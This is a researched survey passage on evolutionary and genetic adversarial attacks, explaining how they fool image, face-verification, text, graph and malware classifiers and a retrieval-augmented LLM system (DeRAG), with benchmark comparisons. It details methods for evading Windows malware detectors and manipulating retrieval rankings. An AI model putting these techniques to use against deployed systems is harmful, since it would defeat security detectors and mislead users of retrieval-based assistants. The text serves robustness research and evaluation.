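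Most of the speed seems to come from the smaller grid. For dodging attacks on SphereFace with 10,000 queries, the version without learned variances, selected coordinates or a grid reached 4.1 levels. Learning the variances reduced this only to 4.0. Changing a random subset of the values at each step gave 3.6, and favouring values with large variances gave 3.3. The full attack, which adds the grid, reached 1.5. But a 15 by 15 grid was too small and left relatively large perturbations.

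With 100,000 queries, the attack found smaller perturbations on CosFace, another face model, than PGD did with gradients. This doesn't mean that labels are more useful than gradients, because PGD looks for the most damaging change within a fixed limit, and the researchers had to search for the smallest limit that worked.

Dong and colleagues also tried impersonation on Tencent's commercial face verification service, using ten pairs of photographs and up to 10,000 queries for each pair. Their attack changed the images by about 13 levels on average, compared with 33 for the Boundary Attack. The 13 levels were far more than the 1.4 on SphereFace after the same number of queries. The service returned a similarity score, which the researchers reduced to a yes or no at a threshold of 90, so a real attacker could have used the score.

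### A population that saves its queries

A (1+1) strategy generates one image at a time, which wastes hardware that can classify many at once. In *Towards Consistent and Efficient Decision-based Attacks*, Duwe, Münz and Hoos instead used diagonal CMA-ES with a population of usually 23 candidates. Their attack, DACES, is untargeted and minimises the L2 distance.

DACES starts from the original image, which makes the fitness flat again. While the model labels every candidate correctly, they all get the same penalty and differ only in distance, so selection would favour the smallest changes and draw the search back to the original. To prevent this, DACES keeps the search centred on the original and strengthens the noise in each generation until candidates cross the decision boundary, then optimises as usual. Duwe and colleagues describe one misclassified candidate as enough to stop strengthening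 the noise, but their printed rule continues while at least 95% of candidates are labelled correctly. With 23 candidates, stopping takes two misclassified candidates, because one would still leave 22 of 23 (95.7%) correct.

Querying every candidate would use up the budget quickly, so DACES does this in three stages:

1. It queries only the candidate closest to the original and assumes that the others are misclassified too.
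2. Once the closest candidate has received the correct label, DACES queries about the best 30% of the population.
3. When three quarters of those have the correct label, it queries the whole population. It can return to the second stage but not the first.

This allows 80% more generations for the same number of queries. The assumption in the first stage can be wrong, because the boundary is nearer in some directions than in others. In the two-pixel example, the model mislabels (0, 0.55) but correctly labels (0.6, 0), which is farther from the original. The risk is smaller early on, when the whole population is well beyond the boundary.

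HopSkipJump, an important rival, estimates a gradient from labels. It first uses binary search to find a point on the boundary, where a small random change has roughly an even chance of altering the label. It queries the model at many such changes, adds up those that leave the label wrong, and subtracts those that restore the correct one. The total points roughly straight away from the correctly labelled region. HopSkipJump steps in this direction, then searches back towards the original for a closer point on the boundary. In the two-pixel example, the direction at (0.67, 0) is (0.6, 0.8), and a step of length 0.3 followed by a binary search reduces the distance from 0.67 to 0.50. An evolution strategy only checks whether its latest image is acceptable, whereas HopSkipJump also uses information from the changes that fail. However, it depends on the boundary being fairly smooth around the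 point.

Duwe and colleagues tested the attacks on 200 images per network with 30,000 queries each. Their score is the area under the graph of perturbation size against queries, so an attack does well if it finds small perturbations early. The table gives the ImageNet scores in thousands, and lower scores are better. CGBA and the Triangle Attack look for closer points by following semicircles and triangles, respectively, across the boundary.

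| Attack | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | Vision transformer | ResNet-101, adversarially trained | Average of seven networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DACES | 108 | 90 | 214 | 185 | 146 |
| HopSkipJump | 123 | 85 | 218 | 363 | 186 |
| (1+1) strategy | 214 | 161 | 380 | 293 | 255 |
| Triangle Attack | 191 | 162 | 381 | 335 | 257 |
| CGBA | 378 | 79 | 103 | 715 | 304 |

The "consistent" in the paper's title means consistent across networks. DACES has the best score on four of the seven and never does very badly, whereas CGBA is the best on the vision transformer but the worst on both standard ResNets. The scores are averages over ten random seeds, and the tables give no spread, so they don't show how much results vary between runs.

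The results on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, are less favourable to DACES. HopSkipJump scored between 5,000 and 7,000 on the three convolutional networks, compared with 20,000 to 21,000 for DACES. The (1+1) strategy also did slightly better than DACES on all three, so a larger population is not always an advantage. Tuning may explain part of DACES's lead on ImageNet, since Duwe and colleagues tuned DACES automatically but ran the other attacks with their original settings.

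DACES took 25 seconds per ImageNet image on a GPU, compared with 75 for CGBA and 300 for the (1+1) strategy. HopSkipJump's code ran only on CPUs, where DACES was only slightly faster, taking 4,332 seconds to HopSkipJump's 4,743. The time saved is useful to someone testing their own model, but in an attack on a remote service, the speed of the replies may matter more.

### Choosing which pixels to restore

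The attacks above make small changes to most of the image, which doesn't help under an L0 limit, where the search has to return pixels to their exact original values. *Query Efficient Decision Based Sparse Attacks Against Black-Box Deep Learning Models* (Vo, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe, 2022) introduces SparseEvo, which reduces the problem to choosing which pixels to restore.

A candidate is a mask with one bit per pixel, or 50,176 bits for a 224 by 224 image. A 0 keeps the original pixel, and a 1 replaces it with the corresponding pixel from the starting image, which already has the wrong label. The search doesn't choose colours, whereas the one-pixel attack needs five numbers for each pixel it changes. The fitness is again the L2 distance, or infinity if the label is no longer wrong.

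The population has ten masks. Each begins with all ones, except for pixels that are the same in both images, and then sets a random 0.4% of the pixels to 0. To make a child, SparseEvo draws two masks at random and mixes them bit by bit. It then combines the mixture with the best mask in the population, keeping a 1 only where both have one. Mutation sets a few of the remaining ones to 0. With eight pixels, this might give:

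| Step | Mask | Changed pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Best mask | 1 1 0 1 1 0 1 1 | 6 |
| Mixture of two others | 1 0 1 1 1 1 1 1 | 7 |
| Ones found in both | 1 0 0 1 1 0 1 1 | 5 |
| After mutation | 1 0 0 1 1 0 0 1 | 4 |

The attacker queries the model once with the resulting image. If the label is still wrong and the image is closer to the original than the worst candidate is, the image replaces that candidate.

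A child can never change a pixel that the best mask has already restored. This speeds up the search but makes it hard to undo a poor choice. When Vo and colleagues let mutation also turn zeros back into ones, the search was slightly slower. On 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, recombination worked better when it included the best mask than when it mixed three random ones. They didn't test mutation alone, so the experiment doesn't show whether recombination is needed. Populations of 10 to 50 gave similar results after 200 queries, while the mutation rate mattered more.

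The next table compares SparseEvo with Pointwise, an earlier label-only attack that restores one colour value at a time, and with PGD₀, which uses gradients. Each figure is the median number of changed pixels, calculated from the reported proportions.

| Dataset and goal | Queries (label-only attacks) | Pointwise | SparseEvo | PGD₀ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, untargeted | 500 | 8 | 5 | 6 |
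| CIFAR-10, targeted | 2,000 | 805 | 26 | 72 |
| ImageNet, untargeted | 5,000 | 60 | 40 | 25 |
| ImageNet, targeted | 20,000 | 50,050 | 380 | 310 |

In one targeted attack, changing 78 of the 50,176 pixels made a model label a traffic light as a street sign. But the median number of changed pixels on ImageNet was still about 2,600 after 10,000 queries.

Pointwise was too slow for targeted attacks on ImageNet, because 20,000 queries let it restore at most 13% of the 150,528 colour values. A pixel counts as restored only when all three of its values are restored. By chance, that would happen for about 0.2% of pixels, which is almost exactly what the experiment found. A version that restores eight values per query did better, leaving an average of 35% of pixels changed after 20,000 queries, but SparseEvo got this down to 1% on the same images.

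*RLGPA* (Zhou, He and colleagues, 2026) reports better results with a single image and no recombination. The attack restores a group of colour values, checks the label, and undoes the change if the label becomes correct. A small neural network sets the size of the groups and the order of testing. In targeted attacks on ResNet-50 with 20,000 queries, 75.5% of ImageNet images ended with at most 0.5% of their values changed, compared with 29% for SparseEvo. In targeted attacks on CIFAR-10, however, SparseEvo was much better early on. After 1,000 queries, 90% of its images had at most 5% of their values changed, compared with 24% for RLGPA.

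The learned choices seem to matter less than the way the attack groups values. On CIFAR-10, the learned version reduced the changes to 1% of values for 59% of images, compared with 57% for a fixed rule that first tests values whose restoration has worked before. When the groups stayed the same throughout the attack, only 21% of images reached that level. Regrouping lets the attack retry a value in a different group after another value has made its first group fail.

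SparseEvo did worse in this comparison than in the 2022 paper on untargeted CIFAR-10 attacks, with a median of about 22 changed pixels after 500 queries instead of 5. Its targeted results were similar or better, so the cause may be specific to the untargeted runs, such as the mutation rate or the starting noise. Vo and colleagues used a mutation rate four times as high for untargeted attacks as for targeted ones, and found that salt-and-pepper noise, which turns scattered pixels black or white, made the best starting image.

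## How are words, programs and graphs searched?

SparseEvo reduces an image attack to a choice of zeros and ones. Text, programs and graphs are already made of discrete choices. A language classifier turns each word into an embedding, a list of numbers that places related words close together, and an attacker with the model's weights can compute a gradient for those numbers. But a gradient step usually ends at a point that doesn't match any word. The attacker then has to round it to the nearest word, and that substitution may have a different effect from the one predicted using the gradient.

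Evolutionary search can avoid rounding because mutation replaces one word with another and recombination copies whole words from two sentences, so every candidate is made of real words. Keeping the perturbation valid is harder. Changing "good" to "bad" alters only one word, but a reader's answer would change too, so the classifier's new answer would be correct. An altered text must therefore keep its meaning, an altered program must still do the same thing, and an altered graph may gain or lose only a few connections. The attacker can check each candidate against the relevant rule or design the encoding so that no candidate can break it.

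### A genetic attack on sentences

Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, built a genetic algorithm that replaces words with near-synonyms. Its mutation has four steps:

1. Choose a word at random, favouring words with many close synonyms and skipping common articles and prepositions.
2. List the word's eight nearest neighbours in a set of embeddings adjusted to bring synonyms together, and drop any that are too far away.
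3. Keep the four that best fit the surrounding words, according to a language model, which estimates how likely a piece of text is.
4. Query the classifier with each of the four in place, and keep the one that gives the target class the highest probability.

Only the last step uses queries, at most four per mutation. The attack starts with 60 mutated copies of the original text. In each of up to 20 generations, it keeps the best text and replaces the other 59 with mutated children, so a full run needs at most about 5,000 queries. A text's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to its target-class probability, and a child takes each word from either parent with equal probability. Recombination is simple because mutation only substitutes words, whereas inserting or deleting them would misalign the parents' positions.

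Take the six-word review "The plot was slow but charming", which a classifier labels as positive. The attacker wants the label "negative" and, for now, can change any number of words. Suppose the population has three candidates:

| Candidate | Text | Probability of "negative" | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The plot was sluggish but charming | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| B | The plot was slow but cute | 0.30 | 0.34 |
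| C | The storyline was slow but charming | 0.22 | 0.25 |

If the draw picks A and B, their child is equally likely to have both changes, only A's, only B's, or neither. Suppose it gets both and reads "The plot was sluggish but cute". Mutation then picks "plot", and the language model keeps four possible replacements. Four queries give the probability of "negative" as 0.46 with "story", 0.52 with "storyline", 0.49 with "narrative" and 0.44 with "scenario", so mutation uses "storyline". The label is now "negative", although a person might still read the sentence as mild praise.

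The real attack counts as a failure if it changes more than 20% of the words in a review. This limit allows only one change in a six-word sentence, so combining A and B would be useless. Recombination can help only when the text is long enough to allow several changes.

The language model checks each substitute only in the sentence where mutation introduced it, so recombination can also put two substitutes side by side that were never checked together. Repeated mutation could move a word away from its original meaning, for example from "film" to "picture" and then to "photograph". *TextAttack* (2020), a software library that includes a version of the attack, lets each word change only once.

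### Success rates and human readers

Alzantot and colleagues used a genetic algorithm to attack a classifier of film reviews that was 90% accurate. The algorithm changed the classifier's label for 97% of 1,000 correctly classified reviews and replaced 14.7% of the words on average. A greedy search with the same mutation but no population succeeded on 52% and replaced 19% of the words.

They also attacked a model that judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The attack succeeded on 70% of 500 examples. It could change only the second sentence, which had nine words on average, so this task's limit of 25% of the words typically allowed two changes.

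To check that the altered reviews still expressed the same opinion, 20 volunteers labelled the sentiment of 100 of them. Their answers matched the original label 92.3% of the time. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023) reports a similar result from a survey of 378 people. Participants correctly labelled 84.2% of texts altered by a faster version of the genetic attack and 88.8% of unaltered texts, a difference that was not statistically significant. They correctly labelled only 63.5% of texts altered by a particle swarm attack.

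An attack can keep a review's sentiment more easily than its meaning, because the review can stay positive while its details change. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020), Morris, Lifland and colleagues asked people whether the genetic attack's changes preserved the meaning of a passage. On a scale from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"), the average answer was 2.70. TextFooler, a greedy attack, scored 3.28, and Morris and colleagues argue that a valid attack should score at least 4. In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2021), crowd workers also tended to disagree that the new words kept the meaning, for every attack tested. Dyrmishi and colleagues found that participants identified 60.3% of the altered texts from nine attacks as the work of a computer.

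Success rates depend heavily on how strict the rules for replacing words are. When Morris and colleagues required closer synonyms and added a grammar check, TextFooler's success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%. The source of synonyms also matters. In one set of tests in *Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization* (2019), a genetic search replaced 9.76% of words when its synonyms came from one source and 5.30% when they came from another. A new attack may succeed more often only because its rules are looser.

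### Does the genetic search earn its queries?

*Searching for a Search Method* (Yoo, Morris and colleagues, 2020) compared search methods while keeping the permitted substitutions the same. If each of W words has T substitutes, there are (T + 1)^W − 1 possible altered texts. With four substitutes per word, a six-word text has 15,624 altered versions and a hundred-word text has about 8 × 10⁶⁹, which is too many for any method to try.

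Greedy search tries every substitute for every word, keeps the best single change, and repeats. Beam search does the same but keeps the best eight texts after each round. Word ranking deletes each word in turn to see how much the prediction depends on it, then replaces words in order of importance. It needs fewer queries because its query count grows in proportion to the length of the text, while greedy and beam search need a number that grows with the square of the length.

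The table gives success rates and average queries per successful attack against BERT, a widely used language model, with synonyms from the WordNet database.

| Search method | Business reviews (Yelp) | Film-review sentences | Sentence pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word ranking by deletion | 54.3% / 238 | 54.0% / 40 | 46.7% / 30 |
| Greedy | 63.2% / 1,480 | 59.4% / 69 | 49.6% / 19 |
| Beam search, eight texts | 67.3% / 9,674 | 65.8% / 303 | 52.6% / 49 |
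| Genetic algorithm | 62.1% / 8,257 | 65.6% / 1,063 | 52.2% / 250 |
| Particle swarm | 74.9% / 28,971 | 65.4% / 2,078 | 51.9% / 975 |

The genetic algorithm usually succeeds only slightly more often than greedy search, if at all, despite using many more queries. Yoo and colleagues tested 15 combinations of classifier, dataset and synonym source. The genetic algorithm had a higher success rate than greedy search in ten of them, but nine of these gains were under three percentage points. It used about 3 to 15 times as many queries. In the other five combinations, all on the longer Yelp reviews, it succeeded less often than greedy search despite using more queries.

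An attacker who wants a higher success rate than greedy search gives can use beam search. The genetic algorithm beat beam search in only one of the 15 combinations and used more queries in 11. Like the genetic algorithm, beam search keeps several candidates, but it never recombines them, so the small gain over greedy search seems to come from having alternatives rather than from recombination.

Yoo and colleagues suggest that the problem may be approximately submodular for models like BERT, meaning that a substitution helps less when the text already contains others. If so, choosing the best single change at each step tends to come close to the best combination. The genetic algorithm is also at a disadvantage on long reviews, because each mutation tries replacing only one random word, and most words matter little. It stopped after 20 generations, and a longer run might have succeeded more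 often but would have needed even more queries to the model.

Morris and colleagues found that, with the same rules for both attacks, the genetic search succeeded more often than TextFooler's greedy search. TextFooler uses word ranking, which saves queries by considering one word at a time. In Yoo and colleagues' results, the genetic algorithm also beats word ranking by deletion in 14 of the 15 combinations. In both studies, then, the genetic search is more successful than the greedy method that uses the fewest queries, but Yoo and colleagues also found that a more thorough greedy method removes most of this advantage.

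### Adding and removing connections

Evolutionary search has done better on graphs, where changes interact more strongly. A graph consists of nodes connected by edges, such as papers connected by citations. A graph neural network can predict each paper's topic from its text and citations, and an attacker can cause mistakes by adding or removing a few edges.

Gradient attacks treat each possible edge as a number between 0 (absent) and 1 (present). The gradient gives the effect of changing one of these numbers slightly, but fully adding or removing the edge can have the opposite effect. In *EvA*, Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and colleagues (2025) also found many pairs of edges where changing either one alone lowered the attacker's objective but changing both raised it. A genetic algorithm tests complete changes, so it can find such pairs by changing both edges at once.

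A graph with 3,000 nodes has about 4.5 million possible edges. EvA numbers these edges and represents each candidate as a short list of edges to flip. Flipping an edge adds it if it is absent and removes it if it is present. The list is only as long as the attacker's budget, so no candidate can exceed the budget.

EvA stores each candidate as a list of edges to flip, which keeps crossover within the attacker's budget. Suppose a graph has ten possible edges and the attacker may flip three. The first parent is the list (1, 2, 3) and the second is (8, 9, 10). Cutting both after the first entry and joining the pieces gives (1, 9, 10), which still has three flips. If each candidate were a string of ten bits instead, joining the first half of the first parent to the second half of the second would produce a child with six flips. If a list contains the same edge twice, the edge flips only once,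 and the child uses less than the full budget.

The search tries to minimize its fitness, which is the network's accuracy on the attacked nodes. Accuracy has no useful gradient, so gradient attacks replace it with a smoother measure. Some of these measures waste the budget by making the network more confident in its wrong answers on nodes it already misclassifies. Accuracy can also be computed when the network returns only labels. One evaluation of the graph returns labels for hundreds of nodes, so the search can compare candidates by how many of those labels are wrong.

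Akhondzadeh and colleagues had to use the model's scores rather than its labels to attack a single node, because a single label can't guide the search. PRBCD, the strongest earlier gradient attack, did better than EvA when only one edge could be changed, but EvA did better with two or more. With up to ten changes, PRBCD failed on 16 nodes of the CoraML citation network and EvA on 2. This fits the idea that the genetic search benefits from finding changes that work together.

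The next table shows the network's accuracy on CoraML after an attack on many nodes. The budget is a percentage of the edges attached to those nodes. The baseline resembles an earlier genetic attack. With the improved mutation, each new edge flip involves at least one attacked node that the network still classifies correctly.

| Version of the attack | 2% budget | 5% budget | 10% budget |
|---|---|---|---|
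| Baseline | 80.3% | 78.9% | 76.9% |
| Improved mutation | 76.7% | 72.5% | 68.8% |
| Accuracy as the fitness | 69.4% | 54.0% | 48.3% |
| Both changes | 69.0% | 53.0% | 42.0% |

Most of the improvement comes from the fitness function. The earlier attack also used a population and crossover, but it optimized a poor substitute for the attacker's goal. This may explain why researchers had considered evolutionary search uncompetitive on graphs.

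On average, EvA lowered accuracy by about 11% more than the best previous attack. The advantage was smaller on a network of computer products sold by Amazon. With a 1% budget, accuracy fell to 72.9% under EvA and 77.3% under PRBCD. With a 10% budget, it fell to 60.1% and 62.0%, a difference smaller than the reported variation between runs.

Larger graphs have far more possible edges, so Akhondzadeh and colleagues split the attacked nodes into groups and attacked one group at a time, keeping the earlier changes. On Ogbn-Arxiv, a large citation network, this reduced accuracy at a 5% budget from 65.2% to 51.6%. Splitting the nodes also improved PRBCD, though EvA remained ahead.

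Even within a total budget, an attacker could give one node a suspicious number of new edges, so EvA can also limit how much each node's edge count grows. When a candidate breaks this limit, the program rebuilds it by adding its edges one at a time and skipping any that would exceed it. The program starts with the edges that are most common in the population, because edges that appear in many surviving candidates have probably helped the attack.

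EvA needs many evaluations, which Akhondzadeh and colleagues acknowledge may be unrealistic against a remote service. They can join all the candidate graphs into one large graph and process it in a single pass, but this saves time only for someone running the model, because an outside attacker would still have to submit every candidate. The results show that evolutionary search can find stronger perturbations than gradient-based attacks, but not that it needs few queries.

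### Programs that must still run

Some attacks on malware classifiers run every candidate program in a sandbox, an isolated test environment, to check that it still works. This is slow, and some malware detects the sandbox and delays its activity. Demetrio, Biggio and colleagues (2020), in *Functionality-preserving Black-box Optimization of Adversarial Windows Malware*, instead limited their genetic search to changes that cannot affect what the program does. A candidate is a list of numbers between 0 and 1, each controlling how far to apply one permitted change. Any combination preserves the program's behaviour, so candidates produced by recombination and mutation do not need to be checked.

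The search minimises

detector's score + λ × size of the change,

where λ sets the importance of keeping the change small. Demetrio and colleagues attacked two detectors that inspect a program without running it. Before the attack, the detectors caught 95% and 69% of malware. After 500 queries with the smallest λ, they caught 14% to 28% and 4% to 6%, depending on the type of change. With the largest λ, the changes were much smaller, but detection rose to 52% to 57% and 39% to 63%.

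The label-only version rules out detected candidates and ranks the rest by size, much as label-only image attacks do. After 30 queries, or three rounds of ten candidates, the first detector's detection rate was 31% to 35% and the second's was 4% to 6%. Another 470 queries lowered the first detector's rate to between 21% and 30%, hardly affected the second's, and made the changes 23% to 44% smaller. Much of the attack's success therefore seems to come from the choice of permitted changes, while evolution mainly makes the changes smaller. Testing random combinations of the same changes would settle this, but Demetrio and colleagues' random baseline used a different kind of change.

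Avoiding the sandbox saves time, though perhaps less than they suggest. They report that an earlier attack needed almost four minutes for 100 queries and that theirs makes 1,400 in the same time. But they also measured 0.6 to 0.9 seconds per query, which allows only about 260 to 400 queries in four minutes unless several run at once.

The attack doesn't work against a detector that runs the program and observes its behaviour, because it only makes changes that leave that behaviour the same.

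### Differential evolution on tokens

Researchers have also applied evolutionary search to whole prompts for large language models, as Dong and colleagues describe in their survey. *DeRAG* (Wang and Yu, 2025) uses differential evolution to attack retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system searches a collection for passages relevant to a question and gives them to a language model, which writes the answer. The attack adds at most five tokens (words or pieces of words) to the question so that the search ranks a chosen irrelevant passage near the top.

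The fitness is the gap in similarity to the question between the chosen passage and the lowest-ranked passage that counts. If only the top ten count, and the tenth scores 0.82 while the chosen passage scores 0.75, the gap is 0.07. The attack succeeds when the gap reaches zero. Calculating the gap requires similarity scores, which a service that returns only an answer wouldn't reveal.

Differential evolution adds a scaled difference of two candidates to a third, but tokens can't be added or subtracted. Wang and Yu therefore do the arithmetic on the tokens' embeddings and round each result to the nearest token. Crossover and selection then work as usual.

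The rounding can cancel the mutation. If all tokens were the same distance D apart, the step F × (b − c) would have length F × D, and for any F below 1, the nearest token to a + F × (b − c) would be a itself. Mutation would then only copy tokens between candidates, and the search could never find a token missing from its starting population. Real tokens aren't evenly spaced, so some steps do reach a new token. But in Wang and Yu's worked example, with F = 0.5, the rounding returns a.

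Tokens could also be numbered instead of represented by embeddings. This would let the search reach new tokens easily, but tokens with neighbouring numbers need not have related meanings, so a small step could have any effect. With either embeddings or numbers, differential evolution loses much of the benefit it has with pixels, where short steps explore the area around a good candidate.

Wang and Yu tested the attack on four collections, using 1,000 documents and 100 questions from each. With a search system based on embeddings, the best version put the chosen passage in the top ten for 52% to 57% of questions on three collections. A gradient attack achieved 46% to 55%, and random tokens 12% to 15%. On the fourth, differential evolution and the gradient attack both reached 100%, but random tokens reached 76%. Differential evolution added fewer than three tokens on average, compared with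 five for the other methods.

As in Roy and colleagues' tests, the random baseline had far fewer attempts, averaging 20 to 44 steps against 496 to 3,403 for differential evolution. The collection had only 1,000 documents, so the top ten was also the top 1%. In a larger collection, many more passages would compete for the top ten places.

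## What if the change must also look natural or work on a physical object?

Most of the attacks described so far accept any perturbation that fools the model and stays within a fixed limit. But a change within the limit can still be easy to see, and one that works in an image file may fail once someone prints it, sticks it to an object and photographs it. An attacker who wants to avoid either problem has a second goal, which usually conflicts with fooling the model because larger changes fool it more easily.

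### Subtracting a penalty for size

The simplest way to handle two goals is to combine them into one fitness, as Su and colleagues' five-pixel attack does with fixed weights. Chen, Su and colleagues (2019), in *POBA-GA*, use a genetic algorithm that ignores size until a candidate fools the model. Let the lead be the highest probability of any wrong class minus the probability of the true class. It is negative while the model is right and positive once the model is wrong. The fitness is

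lead, if the label is still correct;

lead − α × Z / Z_max, if the label is wrong.

Z is the size of the candidate's perturbation, Z_max is the largest size in the population when the attack first succeeds, and α sets the importance of size.

Suppose two candidates both fool the model. One has a lead of 0.90 and a size of 0.60 × Z_max, and the other has a lead of 0.30 and a size of 0.30 × Z_max. With α = 1, their fitnesses are 0.30 and 0.00, so the larger perturbation ranks higher. With α = 3, they are −0.90 and −0.60, so the smaller one ranks higher. The ranking reverses at α = 2. The attacker has to choose α before knowing which trade-offs are possible for the image.

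Chen and colleagues tried several weights on ImageNet and chose α = 3. Larger values hardly reduced the perturbation further, and the lead was still about 0.9.

At this setting, the printed formula can rank a successful candidate below every failed one. For example, a candidate that has only just fooled the model, with a lead of 0.05 and a size of 0.90 × Z_max, has a fitness of −2.65, while no failed candidate can score below −1. Since the algorithm keeps the fittest of the parents and children, it could discard its first successes. Adding α to the fitness of every successful candidate would prevent this. The attack succeeded on 96% of images in one test on VGG19, so the program probably uses a different rule or saves successes as it finds them.

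The mutation operator also helps keep perturbations small. It multiplies a few of the perturbation's values by random factors between 0 and 2, so it can shrink or enlarge an existing change but can't alter a pixel that no starting candidate altered. On ImageNet, each starting candidate has noise at 5,000 to 15,000 points, and the search makes 50 children in each of 400 generations, which takes about 20,000 queries.

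### Measuring what people notice

Chen and colleagues argue that L0, L2 and L-infinity all misjudge how visible a change is. They measure size with an S-shaped curve instead. If a pixel changes by a, on a scale from 0 to 1, it adds

1 / (1 + exp(5.8 − 10|a|)) − 1 / (1 + exp(5.8))

to Z. Raising a change from 0.1 to 0.2 adds only 0.014 to the total, and raising it from 0.9 to 1.0 adds 0.024, but raising it from 0.5 to 0.6 adds 0.24. The curve reflects their view that people can hardly tell two faint specks apart, or two very strong ones, but easily notice a difference in the middle of the range. They support this with nine pictures of noise for the reader to compare, not with an experiment on viewers.

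For the attack itself, they moved the steep part of the curve to changes of about 0.2, because most perturbations are smaller than 0.43. On VGG19 with 5,000 queries, penalising Z gave perturbations about 25% smaller than penalising L2 did, even when measured by L2. This doesn't prove that Z is better, because the same weight can penalise size more strongly under one measure than another, and a larger weight on L2 might have achieved the same reduction.

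Penalties are still common. *Towards Robust Universal Perturbation Attacks* (Wang, Khosravy and colleagues, 2026) uses a penalty in an evolutionary search for a single perturbation that fools a model on many images. *Everyone's a little bit racist* (Cerreta and Costa, 2026) adapts POBA-GA's objective to find image changes that make a classifier perform a task it wasn't built for.

### Keeping several trade-offs at once

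Multi-objective selection compares candidates by dominance, so it doesn't need a weight chosen in advance. One candidate dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The candidates that no other dominates form the Pareto front.

Take four candidates, where lower values are better on both objectives:

| Candidate | Probability of the true class | Changed pixels | Dominated by |
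|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 60 | – |
| B | 0.45 | 25 | – |
| C | 0.50 | 40 | B |
| D | 0.80 | 5 | – |

B is better than C on both objectives, so C is not on the front. None of A, B and D dominates another, because switching from one to another improves one objective but worsens the other.

NSGA-II, a widely used multi-objective algorithm, sorts the parents and children into successive fronts. The second front contains the candidates dominated only by members of the first front. The algorithm fills the next generation from the first front, then from the second, and so on. If the next generation has three places, A, B and D survive.

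If there are only two places, NSGA-II keeps the candidates from the less crowded parts of the front. For each objective, it measures the gap between a candidate's two neighbours as a share of the front's full range, then adds these shares to get the candidate's crowding distance. Candidates at the ends have only one neighbour, so the algorithm gives them an infinite distance to ensure they survive. It therefore keeps A and D and drops B. This preserves the widest range of trade-offs, but D has changed only five pixels and is far from fooling the model. B may have been a better starting point for a small perturbation that works.

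With a weighted penalty, the choice would instead depend on the weight. If the attacker minimises the true-class probability plus w × (changed pixels / 60), the best candidate is A at w = 0.2, B at w = 1 and D at w = 2. A Pareto search can also keep useful candidates that wouldn't have the best score at any weight. For example, if B's probability were 0.65, neither A nor D would dominate it, but at every weight one of them would have a better score.

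At the end of the search, the attacker takes the smallest perturbation on the front that fools the model. The drawback is that much of the population may be small changes that don't fool it.

### Does a second objective improve differential evolution?

*On the Strengths of Pure Evolutionary Algorithms in Generating Adversarial Examples* (Bartlett, Liem and Panichella, 2023) compares single-objective and two-objective versions of differential evolution. Both versions search for perturbations that close the gap between the top two classes and then raise the wrong class's probability. The two-objective version also minimises the number of changed pixels, using NSGA-II's sorting.

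A candidate is a variable-length list of pixels and their new colours. To make a child, the algorithm adds at least one pixel, deletes one, or applies a differential evolution (DE) step to the colours, each with probability one third. It then pools all 20 parents and 20 children and keeps the best 20, whereas standard DE compares each child only with its parent.

Bartlett and colleagues attacked five ImageNet classifiers (VGG16, VGG19 and three ResNets) with 50 images and ran each version of the attack ten times per image. They chose images that VGG19 classified correctly with a probability between 0.8 and 0.9, so the results don't cover images it classified with higher confidence.

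On VGG16, the single-objective version changed 67 pixels on average and took 32 generations, or about 640 queries. The two-objective version changed 54 pixels, about a fifth fewer, but took 90 generations, or about 1,800 queries, nearly three times as many.

The other classifiers showed a similar trade-off. Depending on the classifier, the two-objective version changed significantly fewer pixels on 31 to 36 of the 50 images, while the single-objective version had a significantly higher success rate on 6 to 17. The two-objective version did not have a significantly higher success rate on any image.

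Both versions did far better than BMI-FGSM, an earlier attack that uses DE to approximate the gradient's signs. BMI-FGSM fooled VGG16 on only 11 of the 50 images and changed nearly 9,000 pixels on average. But it had only 20 candidates here, when it normally uses hundreds, and it isn't designed to limit the number of changed pixels. Its running times aren't comparable because it ran on a CPU and the other attacks ran on a GPU.

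The DE step probably contributes less than the attack's name suggests. It computes a pixel's new colour from three other candidates, and if one of them hasn't changed that pixel, the algorithm treats its colour there as black. An ImageNet image has 50,176 pixels, so early in the search the other candidates will rarely have changed the same one. All three colours are then black, which makes the new colour black too. This would explain a tendency that Bartlett, Liem and Panichella (2024) report in *Multi-objective differential evolution in the generation of adversarial examples*, where the attacks often produce black pixels.

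### Four multi-objective versions

The 2024 study extended the comparison to 150 images and three more algorithms, with up to 600 generations per run. MOEA/D splits the problem into many single-objective ones, each with its own weights. NSGA-III and AGE-MOEA sort candidates into fronts as NSGA-II does, but use different rules to choose within a front.

NSGA-III and AGE-MOEA are designed for problems with many objectives, where dominance alone rarely ranks one candidate above another. If objectives are unrelated, the chance that one of two random candidates dominates the other is 1/2 with two objectives, 1/4 with three and 1/16 with five, so with many objectives almost the whole population is on the first front. Bartlett and colleagues gave these algorithms only the same two objectives as the others, so the study doesn't show whether a third objective would help or hurt.

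The single-objective version again had the highest success rate. NSGA-II changed the fewest pixels. The other three multi-objective algorithms changed more pixels than the single-objective version, even though minimising that number was one of their objectives, and MOEA/D changed by far the most. The choice of selection rule therefore mattered more than adding an objective. With a population of only 20, most of the rules seem to have spread the search too thinly.

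### Shrinking the perturbation afterwards

An attacker can also fool the model first and remove unnecessary changes later. In the 2024 study, Bartlett and colleagues repeatedly picked a changed pixel at random and moved its colour towards the original in steps, as long as the label stayed wrong. If the pixel reached its original colour, they dropped it from the list of changed pixels. This removal step needs only the model's label and doesn't use a population.

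The table gives their results for one photograph of a Welsh springer spaniel.

| Search method | Changed pixels before | Changed pixels after | Repetitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-objective DE | 28 | 3 | 85 |
| NSGA-II | 16 | 2 | 47 |
| NSGA-III | 20 | 5 | 48 |
| AGE-MOEA | 48 | 9 | 102 |
| MOEA/D | 6,098 | 3 | 7,739 |

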